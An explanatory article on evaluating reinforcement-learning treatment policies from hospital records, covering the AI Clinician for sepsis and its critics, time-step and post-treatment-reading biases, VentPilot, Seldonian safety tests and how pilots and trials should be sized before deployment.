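Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the main cause of death in hospitals. Doctors support a failing circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program to recommend doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* and Gross's *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) later summarised the method.

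1. The researchers took 17,083 adults with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database and cut each stay into 4-hour blocks.
2. A clustering algorithm assigned every block to one of 750 states, each a group of similar readings.
3. The fluids and vasopressors given in a block formed one of 25 possible actions.
4. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and returns ran from −100 to +100. Without discounting, an average return of 50 would mean that 75% of patients survived.
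5. Policy iteration then produced the recommendations. It computes the value of a policy in the estimated process, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes.
6. The researchers estimated the new policy's value with weighted importance sampling.

Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the program's choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". As further evidence, they reported that mortality in an independent validation cohort was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's. Imperial College London announced the work in an article by Kate Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, which described a system that had learned from about 100,000 patients. That figure presumably includes the validation cohort, since the training set was much smaller.

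The 750 groups define a function class in which each Q-function has one value per group and action, or 18,750 values in total. Realisability requires that all patients in a group have the same expected outcome under the same treatment. If every patient contributed 20 blocks, there would be about 18 records per value on average, and far fewer for unusual doses.

The main estimate used importance sampling, which avoided the worst of this, but the researchers had to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each action. Two patients in the same group may look quite different to the doctor at the bedside.

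### What the critics found

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Omer Gottesman and co-authors, including members of the AI Clinician team, examined the evaluation of sepsis policies. They warned that how a patient's history is summarised, the variance of the estimators and confounding in informal comparisons can each make an estimate misleading.

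The variance problem is the same as in the coin-toss example. Even if clinicians chose the same dose as a deterministic policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, only about 12 patients in 1,000 would receive the policy's dose at all 20 steps. In practice this is a failure of coverage, which can be detected from the effective sample size.

The dose-matching argument has a different weakness, which is confounding by severity. Suppose 800 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 10% of them die, while 200 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 50% of them die. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the clinicians' doses only in the first group, so mortality is 10% where the doses match and 50% where they don't. Yet following this policy could kill many of the severely ill patients. Gottesman and co-authors reported a similar pattern for policies that gave random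 doses or none at all. Low mortality where doses match doesn't reveal the confounding, even if the result is repeated in a second hospital database, because doctors everywhere give larger doses to sicker patients.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Russell Jeter and co-authors instead examined the treatment the program recommended for individual patients. According to Sun and Tang's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), one of the group's objections was that 4-hour blocks may be too coarse to capture rapid changes in physiology. For example, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one block. This objection concerns how the researchers prepared the data, so an estimate computed on the same blocks cannot show whether it is right.

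### What the original team did next

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave further details of the method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They said they did so because the method differed from earlier work and because there was a gap between the two communities they were addressing, intensive care and machine learning.

Later work studied how doctors respond to the recommendations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. Experts selected twelve of them to include cases where the program's fluid dose, its vasopressor dose or both resembled what clinicians had done. An experiment like this can measure whether a recommendation changes a prescription, but not whether the change helps, because no patient receives the prescribed treatment.

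Komorowski, the AI Clinician's first author, and Rincon and colleagues argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (2026) that current models cannot distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying. Their viewpoint article reports no trial of the AI Clinician, but it warns that historical datasets can bias models towards escalating treatment, a plausible problem for the AI Clinician and similar programs. If staff recognise that a patient is dying and move to comfort care, the record contains low doses followed by a death. A model that treats every death as a failure of treatment will count this as evidence for higher doses. Unless the database records the goals of care, this is hidden confounding, and it also biases off-policy estimates made from the same records.

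Gross found a further problem in a policy trained on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records, following the AI Clinician's design. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the benchmark, but it relied mostly on the doses a patient had already received and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. The benchmark is a fixed Markov decision process, so a program called a model checker can compute survival probabilities exactly, without statistical estimation.

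This strategy makes sense in the log, where earlier doses reflect the clinicians' judgement of the patient. Once the program chooses the doses, they reflect only its own earlier choices. Gross notes that standard evaluation does not reveal this weakness. The exact survival probability did not reveal it either, because it is exact for the fitted process and not for patients. The recorded state is probably at fault, because it leaves the policy to infer severity from past treatment, but a policy can also learn to do this by chance in training.

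### Does the length of the time step matter?

Nearly all sepsis studies copied the 4-hour time steps. Sun and Tang tested steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on MIMIC-III patients, in what they describe as the first controlled comparison of step lengths. They kept the patients, learning algorithms and range of settings the same, and scaled the fluid doses to the length of the step.

Changing the time step changes the evaluation as well as the policy. Each trajectory covers up to 80 hours, which makes up to 10 decisions at 8-hour steps and 80 at 1-hour steps, so importance sampling is much noisier with the shorter steps. Sun and Tang capped the product of importance ratios at $1.438^H$ for a trajectory of $H$ steps. The cap is about 38 at 10 steps, 1,400 at 20 and 4 trillion at 80, so with 1-hour steps it does little to prevent a single patient from dominating the estimate.

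They also softened each policy before scoring it, so that it follows the learned recommendation with a probability of 90% and imitates the clinicians otherwise. Each disagreement then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of reducing it to zero. This makes the estimate less erratic, but the estimate is for the softened policy rather than the learned one.

To compare policies on equal terms, Sun and Tang tested each one on records with other step lengths. An 8-hour policy tested on 1-hour records repeats each action eight times. Testing a 1-hour policy on 8-hour records is harder because those records do not contain the patient's condition after the first hour. The policy has to choose once and repeat that choice for the rest of the block, so it loses the ability to react to changes within the block, which is the reason for having a 1-hour policy.

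The effect of step length depended on the training method. When the learning algorithm used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall. The pattern was different when a neural network learned this behaviour alongside the policy.

The study shows that an apparently minor choice in preparing the data can change which policy looks best. An analyst who uses only 4-hour blocks cannot tell from the resulting estimate how much it depends on the block length. Because these are offline estimates, the study does not establish that patients would do better with hourly decisions.

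### Readings taken after the treatment

A more serious flaw can arise inside each block. If an analyst averages a patient's readings over four hours and pairs the average with the treatment from the same four hours, some readings come from after the treatment, so the recorded state includes part of the treatment's effect. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on this problem in sepsis models, *Off by a beat: the effects of temporal misalignment in reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, by Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo.

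A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with a dangerously low blood pressure of 55, and staff give a vasopressor to 500 of them, chosen at random.

- In half of the treated patients, the pressure rises to 75 after an hour, and 90% of them survive.
- In the other half it stays at 55, and 40% survive.
- Untreated patients also stay at 55, and 50% survive.

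Treatment therefore raises survival from 50% to 65%. But the database stores the average pressure over four hours, which is 70 for the patients who responded and 55 for everyone else.

| Recorded pressure | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% (250 patients) | No records |
| 55 | 40% (250 patients) | 50% (500 patients) |

At a recorded pressure of 55, treatment looks harmful because the patients it helped are counted in the other row. A learner will conclude that it should treat at 70 and not at 55. The offline estimate for this policy is $0.25\times90\%+0.75\times50\%=60\%$, above the clinicians' 57.5%. At the bedside, every patient arrives at 55, so the policy treats nobody and 50% survive.

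The usual checks do not reveal the bias. A table with one entry per row and action contains the right averages for these records, so a richer function class would not change the estimate. Importance sampling also gives 60%, with an effective sample size of 727 out of 1,000 and an average weight of exactly 1. Staff assigned treatment at random, so there was no confounding when they did so, but the analyst later introduced a similar bias by grouping patients by something the treatment had changed. Records from held-out patients would confirm the estimate because they went through the same averaging.

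An analyst who still has the timestamps can detect the problem by checking whether every reading in the recorded state was available when the clinician chose the dose. This check is impossible if the file contains only 4-hour averages.

### Does shifting the readings solve it?

The standard fix is to pair each treatment with the readings from the previous block, as Sun and Tang did. Frost and colleagues show that this fix creates a new distortion when clinicians react quickly.

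Suppose a patient's glucose averages 140 mg/dL from four to eight in the morning. At nine it reaches 260, a nurse raises the insulin rate, and by half past eleven it is down to 160. The average for the second block is 210. With the shifted pairing, the log contains a patient at 140 who received more insulin and then rose to 210, so the spike that led the nurse to raise the rate appears to result from the extra insulin.

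Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens among patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, grouping reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and this share rose with block length. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

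Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial to find out whether such distortions affect outcomes. They used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which US regulators accept in place of animal studies for testing automated insulin systems. The researchers changed the simulator so that decisions came at irregular intervals, trained an agent in it to stand in for a competent clinician, and used the agent's decisions as the log. They then made several versions of the log and trained three algorithms on each, one that imitates the logged decisions and two that try to improve on them.

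| Version of the log | True performance of the learned policies | FQE's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Original irregular timing | Well above the simulated clinician for both improving algorithms | Close to the truth |
| Interpolated to every 10 minutes | A modest gain for one algorithm, none for the others | Close to the truth |
| 2-hour blocks | No improvement on the simulated clinician | Far too high |
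| 4-hour blocks | Worse than the simulated clinician for all three | Far too high |

Policies trained on 4-hour blocks performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original log. For the improving algorithms trained on blocked data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the simulated clinician's, but their actual returns at best matched the clinician's. A hospital that relied on those estimates would have chosen to replace its clinicians' good care with a worse policy.

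The policies trained on interpolated records also did poorly, but FQE rated them poorly too. Interpolation preserves the order of events, so FQE could still detect a bad policy. However, interpolated records make it look as if the program can change the dose every ten minutes, and a policy trained on them may choose a dose that is dangerous if it runs for two hours.

The better policies came from a model that keeps the real intervals, called a semi-Markov decision process. Its Bellman equation discounts by the time that actually passed:

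$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R+\gamma^{\tau}Q^\pi(s',\pi)\,\big|\,s,a\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the time until the next decision and $R$ is the discounted reward collected in between. With fixed intervals it reduces to the ordinary equation. Of the 50 studies in the review, 43 had resampled their records and only one modelled irregular timing explicitly.

Data preparation is the main cause of the overestimates, since the same simulator, algorithms and evaluation method gave accurate results on the original log. The published version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, concludes that standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect the weakness when it uses similarly resampled data. FQE computes the policy's value in the process that the log describes, and after blocking, the log described a process that no real patient goes through.

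The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Frost and colleagues note that the simulator's observations are simpler than those in a real record, which may make blocking more harmful. The simulator's decision times were also random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas nurses return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. This difference in timing could make the effect larger or smaller, because a model that keeps real intervals would have to represent why they vary.

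### VentPilot

Clinicians adjust ventilator settings repeatedly, as they do sepsis doses, and the outcome comes days later. An early system, VentAI, also used 4-hour steps. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for standard care, with VentAI reaching 84.1 in a second database. VentAI also recommended more setting changes per patient than clinicians made. Long sequences of such changes will be rare in the log, so the large estimated gain applies to care that few recorded patients received.

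Lee and colleagues published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. It learns ventilator settings from recorded stays and incorporates intensive-care doctors' preferences. In the Nonalgorithmic commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the study, which included 4,296 adults.

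| Group | Patients | Additional ventilator-free days with closer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,002 | Not applicable |
| Internal validation, Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | 5.0 |
| External validation, Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | 3.1 |

Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first four weeks on which a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. The researchers compared patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations with patients whose care was further from them, after weighting the groups to balance recorded differences. Nobody assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

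The comparison is a more careful version of the AI Clinician's dose-matching argument, but it has the same weakness, because agreement with the program may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. Suppose that easy patients average 20 ventilator-free days and difficult ones 8, whatever settings they receive. If 70% of the high-agreement group are easy, against 30% of the low-agreement group, the groups differ by 4.8 days although the settings have no effect. Weighting removes the part of this difference that the recorded variables capture, but how much remains is unknown.

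A patient's improvement can also lead to agreement between the program and clinicians. A recovering patient needs only routine settings, which a program trained on routine care is likely to recommend.

The benefit was larger in Seoul (5.0 days) than at Mayo (3.1), but the Seoul group was smaller and chance could easily explain the gap, so there is little reason to expect VentPilot to work better in Seoul. If ventilator-free days have a standard deviation of 10 and each group splits evenly between agreement and disagreement, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 days for Seoul and 1.2 for Mayo, before weighting widens both.

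Lee and colleagues also used FQE, which gave a higher estimated value for VentPilot than for the clinicians' observed behaviour. This estimate is in units of the study's reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. It is meant to estimate what would happen if VentPilot's policy made every decision, whereas the comparison of patients concerns care that happened to resemble VentPilot's advice. It also depends on the usual assumptions about the function class, coverage and hidden confounding.

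Both results come from retrospective records of care that clinicians chose, so an unrecorded sign that a patient was about to recover could raise both. The two results therefore should not be treated as confirming each other. Neither establishes that patients would spend fewer days on a ventilator if doctors followed VentPilot. Nonalgorithmic reports that the researchers acknowledge these limits and call for clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

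### Trials in patients

Prospective evidence of this kind remains scarce. Frost and colleagues counted three human trials, one of them on insulin delivery in diabetes, and describe the evidence for real-world performance across healthcare as very limited. The AI Clinician and VentPilot papers both base their claims of benefit on retrospective records.

Prospective studies do not always test benefit either. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a multi-hospital observational study of another program that recommends ventilator settings. The main measure is the proportion of time that the settings staff choose are within the program's recommended ranges. The researchers will also record whether staff change settings in the same direction as the program recommends, and how much time passes between a recommended change and staff making the same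 change.

These measurements avoid some of the problems of old databases. The program has only the readings available at the time, so it cannot use one taken after the decision. Staff may also make many of its recommended changes an hour later, which would suggest that it detects the same signs sooner. But the rate of agreement between the program and the staff is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. At 100% the program would change no settings, and at 20% it could be much better or much worse than the staff. The patients' outcomes would still result from the settings the staff chose.

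## How should an estimate enter the decision to deploy?

Besides adopting or dropping a policy, a team can use a promising offline estimate to reject weak candidates, keep changes small, or decide which new data to collect. Each of these practices relies on a weaker form of at least one assumption behind the estimate.

### Rejecting policies and limiting changes

An estimate needs the least justification when a team uses it to reject a policy, because a mistake would mean missing an improvement rather than harming someone. In the insulin example, the additive model led the analyst to reject a policy that might have been better than the standard dose. Clinicians can also reject a policy by reading its recommendations. A policy that gives insulin to a patient whose glucose is already 60 mg/dL is dangerous whatever its estimated value. A policy that passes this screening may still be harmful,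 since the log may lack the actions that distinguish it from other policies.

Keeping the target policy close to current practice weakens the coverage assumption. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives rules of thumb based on an estimated bound on the density ratio. Coverage is reasonable if the bound is below about 30. Between 30 and 100 the team should be cautious, and above 100 it should collect more data or move the target policy towards the behaviour policy. Moving the target policy can limit how much it improves on current practice. In the coin-toss problem, overruling the coin in favour of A in 5% of decisions keeps the importance weights small but raises the value only from 6.4 to 6.7, while always choosing A would give 12.8.

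Limiting the share of patients affected gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the function class or on hidden confounding. If a program changes the treatment of 3% of patients and everyone else's care stays the same, overall survival can change by at most 3 percentage points, although survival among the affected patients could fall by much more.

### Tests that a policy must pass before release

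In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues proposed algorithms that return a new policy only when the data give strong evidence that it is safe. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and included a version for sequential decisions.

1. Split the logged trajectories into two sets.
2. Use one set to choose a candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
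3. Use the other set to calculate a high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's value, by importance sampling.
4. Release the candidate only if the bound is at least the value of current practice. Otherwise return "no solution found" and change nothing.

The user can apply the test to a specific harm instead of the overall reward. In a simulation of insulin doses before meals, Thomas and colleagues used a Seldonian algorithm, which required 95% confidence that a new policy would not make low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the starting policy with one to five months of simulated data. Its guarantee is approximate because it relies on assumptions such as normally distributed averages.

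The test avoids the realisability assumption but needs correct logging probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. It can also require a lot of data. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 100 points, decisions come in sequences of 20, and no single-step ratio exceeds 1.05. Using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, an estimated gain of 4 points passes only with at least about 6,600 trajectories. If the ratios can reach 1.2, the test needs about 1.4 million. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes such bounds as conservative but protective against worst-case outcomes.

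The stated error rate applies to a single test. If a team tests 20 policies that are all worse than current practice, each on separate records, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

Corrupted data can defeat the test. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas added false trajectories to logs of 1,500 from a small grid world and a diabetes simulator. In both, the new policy was worse than the old one. One false trajectory was enough to make the test approve the new policy with weighted importance sampling, and 49 were enough with ordinary importance sampling. They chose the most damaging trajectories possible, so a typical recording error would do less harm. But they point out that a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 trajectories in a morning.

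Panacea limits the effect of corrupted trajectories by capping the importance weights. With a suitable cap, it took 65 false trajectories instead of one to defeat the weighted test in the diabetes simulator. The user has to supply an upper limit on the number of corrupted trajectories, and a tighter cap makes it harder for good policies to pass. Capping does not protect against an error that affects the whole log, such as 4-hour averages that include readings taken after the dose.

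### Adding randomisation to future logs

A team that can influence how it collects the next log can fix problems that no estimator can fix afterwards. In the insulin example, the log has no high doses for patients at 300 mg/dL. Suppose clinicians agree to give the high dose to 10% of these patients, chosen at random. Among 1,000 new patients, about 200 will have that reading and 20 of those will receive the high dose. These 20 patients are enough to estimate the missing success rate to within about 0.22, and therefore the policy's value to within about 0.04. Without them, the value could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. Randomisation also rules out hidden confounding for this choice and provides the exact probabilities for importance sampling.

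Douglas and colleagues work out which probabilities give the most accurate estimate for one-step decisions with yes-or-no outcomes. If the designer knows nothing about the future target policy or the outcomes, choosing every action equally often minimises the worst-case error. If the designer knows both, the best logging probabilities satisfy

$$\pi_D(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)},$$

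where $x$ describes the user and $\mu(a,x)$ is the probability of success. For example, take a target policy that chooses equally between two articles with click rates of 81% and 1%. The formula gives the popular article 90% of the log. The estimate then has about a third of the variance that the team would get by running the target policy itself, and 73% of visitors click during logging instead of 41%.

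In practice the designer uses predicted click rates, since anyone who knew the true rates would not need the estimate. Douglas and colleagues show that errors in these predictions always increase the variance, and recommend shrinking the predictions towards their average. Even rough predictions can help a lot. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a policy that showed only the ten most promising items were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform logging. But the target policy also chose among the ten best items, and the concentrated log would be useless for evaluating a later policy that showed different ones.

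The approach is harder to apply to long treatments because few randomised patients would match the target policy at every step. A hospital would learn more by randomising one or two important decisions and leaving the rest of the treatment unchanged.

### Spending a small live budget

If a team can try policies briefly in the real environment, it can use offline estimates to choose which to try first. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and Paine, 2021) starts with the offline estimates and updates them after each live run. Its method assumes that policies that choose similar actions have similar values, so each run also informs the estimates for untried policies.

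As a simplified example, suppose the errors in the offline estimates have a standard deviation of 5, and the errors in a live run have a standard deviation of 3. If policy A scores 6 points below its offline estimate in the live run, the best revised estimate for A is 4.4 points lower. B's estimate falls by 4.0 points if its offline error has a correlation of 0.9 with A's, and C's falls by only 0.4 if the correlation is 0.1. The team should therefore try C next, unless its offline estimate was well below the others.

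In tests that included real robots, Konyushkova and colleagues did better with this method than with offline estimates or live runs alone. The method depends less on realisability as live results gradually replace the offline estimates, but a poor measure of similarity between policies can spread an error from one policy to others. The advantage of careful selection can also be small. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reports that choosing policies at random can compete with offline selection methods, especially when the team can do only a few live runs.

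More recent methods also train the candidates on the live runs used to evaluate them. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of interactions between measuring candidates and improving them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts each candidate's progress and continues with the one whose forecast is closest to the best value so far, relative to the forecast's uncertainty. Training during live runs suits a laboratory robot better than a hospital, where a policy that keeps changing is hard to supervise.

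### The cost of verifying a policy

Finding a good policy can take far less data than proving that it is good. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a choice among several actions. The log contains many records of the best action and none of the others. A cautious algorithm avoids untried actions and so returns the best one, but it cannot know that it has done so. To guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that the choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it needs at least on the order of

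$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

new records of every other action. For ten actions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,200 records for each of nine actions, ignoring constants.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show that the precision needed to verify a policy depends on how far it is from the best one, so ruling out a policy that falls short by 0.2 takes much less data than ruling out one that falls short by 0.01. In one of their constructions, combining the log with live exploration also reduces the number of live episodes from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon^{8/5}$, or from 10,000 to about 1,600 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. These results assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the function class matters even when live data are available.

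A hospital usually only needs to know whether the new policy is better than current practice, which is an easier question than whether the policy is nearly the best possible.

### Deciding whether an adaptive experiment is worthwhile

Companies can also use offline evaluation to choose between an ordinary A/B test and an adaptive experiment, which shifts people towards treatments that seem to work for people like them. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) uses records from finished A/B tests to estimate whether the benefit of an adaptive experiment would justify its added complexity. It fits several adaptive policies on one part of the records and evaluates them on another part with a doubly robust estimator.

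| Dataset | Records | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Hillstrom, email marketing | 64,000 | Adaptive and best fixed policies overlap, so little reason to switch |
| Criteo, online advertising | 2.5 million | Adaptive policies are clearly better |
| LaLonde, job training | 614 | No clear difference, with poor overlap |

These verdicts on adaptive experiments remain untested because nobody ran the experiments. Alves and colleagues did check the method on artificial data. When the best treatment depended on a person's category, the adaptive policies succeeded in 69% to 71% of simulated decisions, compared with about 47% for the fixed ones. When no useful information about people was available, always choosing the better treatment worked as well as adapting.

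The simulator used the same success probabilities as the artificial log, and the researchers describe it as a best case. They warn against relying on how the top policies rank. In one setting, an adaptive policy scored higher than the policy that always makes the best choice (0.720 against 0.678), which can only be due to chance. The study covers one-step decisions, so it provides no evidence about long courses of treatment.

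An improvement also has to justify its cost. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, calculate a confidence interval for the gain of the best policy in a chosen set over a baseline. The project is probably worthwhile if the bottom of the interval is well above the cost of developing and deploying a policy, and probably not if the top is below that cost. Their method remains valid when the experiment gave weaker treatments less and less often. They applied it to job assistance for refugees in Jordan and generally found smaller benefits than the original analysis, but confirmed that personalised assistance helped Syrian refugees.

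### Silent running, staged release and trials

In silent running, the program receives live data and records its recommendations, but staff do not see them. This tests whether the live data match the log. For example, a reading that arrives an hour after the decision will be missing when the program makes its recommendation. The hospital can also count how often the program recommends a dose that staff rarely give, and ask clinicians why they chose differently. Their answers may reveal information that the database lacks.

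Silent running cannot show what the recommended doses would have done. It also tests the program only in conditions that the staff's treatment produced. If the program disagrees with staff on 10% of decisions, independently each time, 88% of patients will have at least one disagreement within 20 decisions. After the first disagreement, a patient's condition may differ from what it would have been under the program.

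In a staged release, the team applies the policy to a few patients first and more later, following stopping rules set in advance. The early stages usually catch large harms but often miss moderate ones. Suppose that 1% of patients normally have a severe episode of low blood sugar, and that the team will stop if three or more of the first 50 patients have one. This rule has a 1.4% chance of stopping a harmless policy. If the policy raises the rate of severe episodes to 8%, the chance of stopping is 77%, but if it raises the rate to 4%, the chance is 32%.

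Repeated checks for benefit need stricter thresholds than a single check. If a team tests at the usual 5% level after each of five equal stages, a policy with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect at least once.

A randomised trial needs no function class, density ratio or assumption about hidden confounding, because it compares measured outcomes in similar groups. Its result can still be wrong by chance or fail to carry over to other hospitals. Staff who learn from the program may also change how they treat the comparison group. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients. With 20 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same ward, the trial needs nearly twice as many.

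### One decision with numbers

Suppose a hospital measures the percentage of time that each patient's glucose stays in the target range. Offline evaluation predicts that a new policy would raise the average by 4 points. A sensitivity analysis that allows for a plausible amount of hidden confounding gives an interval from −3 to 9 points. The interval doesn't show how likely each value is, so the hospital can't infer that a gain is more likely than a loss just because most of the interval is positive. The true change could also lie outside the interval if the model is misspecified.

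The hospital decides to run a pilot that assigns patients at random to the new policy or current practice. The outcome has a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2\times400\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

patients. Showing that the policy is better than current practice if the true gain is 4 requires 393 patients per group. Ruling out a loss of 3 if the true gain is 4 is easier, because the two values are 7 points apart. It requires 129 per group, which the hospital can afford. The 95% margin of error is then 4.9 points.

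| Measured gain | 95% interval | What the hospital can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 to 10.9 | Any average loss |
| 4 | −0.9 to 8.9 | A loss of 3, but not a small loss |
| 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 | Neither a loss of 3 nor a gain of 4 |
| −3 | −7.9 to 1.9 | The predicted gain of 4 |

If the policy has no effect, the pilot has less than a one-in-four chance of ruling out a loss of 3. It also provides little information about rare harms. If none of the 129 patients under the new policy has a severe episode, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

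The hospital should not simply average the pilot with the offline estimate. Suppose the offline gain of 4 has a bootstrap standard error of 1 and the pilot measures a gain of 0. Weighting the two by their stated precision gives a gain of 3.4, with an interval of 1.6 to 5.3. The bootstrap error leaves out confounding and misspecification, so the offline estimate gets too much weight and the hospital would report a clear benefit that the pilot did not show.

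If the pilot measures a gain of 4 points, a sensible next step is a larger trial, sized to allow for staff who ignore the recommendations. If non-adherence halves the gain to 2 points, the trial needs about 1,570 patients per group instead of 393.

### What a report should state

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Omer Gottesman and co-authors tell readers to ask whether the program had all the variables that influenced clinicians' decisions, how many patients actually inform the estimate, and whether the policy will behave as intended in use. Other guidelines cover later stages, including DECIDE-AI for early clinical studies of AI decision support and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. For offline estimates, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting effective sample sizes and the upper quantiles of the weights, and fitting any supporting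 models on records not used for evaluation.

Together with the failures in earlier sections, these recommendations suggest that a report should state:

- the function class, including features, network size and training length, how the team chose it, and how much the estimate changes under other reasonable choices;
- the effective sample size, the largest weights, the average weight before rescaling, and how often the target policy takes actions that are rare or absent in the log;
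- whether the logging probabilities are recorded or estimated and, if estimated, from which variables and with what held-out accuracy;
- the length of the time step, and whether every reading in the recorded state was available before the decision;
- how many policies and estimators the team tried, and whether it chose them before seeing the final evaluation records;
- every check the team ran, including those that failed, with the thresholds it used;
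- the assumptions that remain untested, usually realisability and the absence of hidden confounding, with a sensitivity range and the reason for its limit.

A confidence interval should come with a note on which of these sources of error it covers.

### How much evidence should come before a limited release?

Some researchers think that a good offline result can justify deployment. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, if the confidence interval is narrow and lies above the behaviour policy's value, "deployment is supported by the data". Supporters of limited release can add that if a policy really would save 4 more patients in every 100, a hospital that waits a year to use it loses those patients. Prospective evidence also can't be collected until somebody receives the new treatment.

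Others want prospective evidence before anyone relies on the policy, even when the method comes with a guarantee. Thomas and colleagues state that their insulin algorithm is not for direct clinical use. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* calls its example a proof of concept and says that real use requires medical researchers, safety measures and approval from an ethics board. Ozisik and Thomas write that mathematical guarantees do not replace medical oversight.

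The two sides disagree partly because they have different applications in mind. A shop that records its randomisation can estimate one-step effects without a value function, see the results within days and reverse a bad change, so a limited release on offline evidence is reasonable. An intensive-care unit usually lacks the logging probabilities, waits longer for outcomes and cannot undo a death. Anyone who argues that delay would harm its patients is assuming the benefit that is in doubt. A good offline estimate, a sensitivity range without serious harm and a review by clinicians can justify a small, supervised and randomised pilot, but not routine use.
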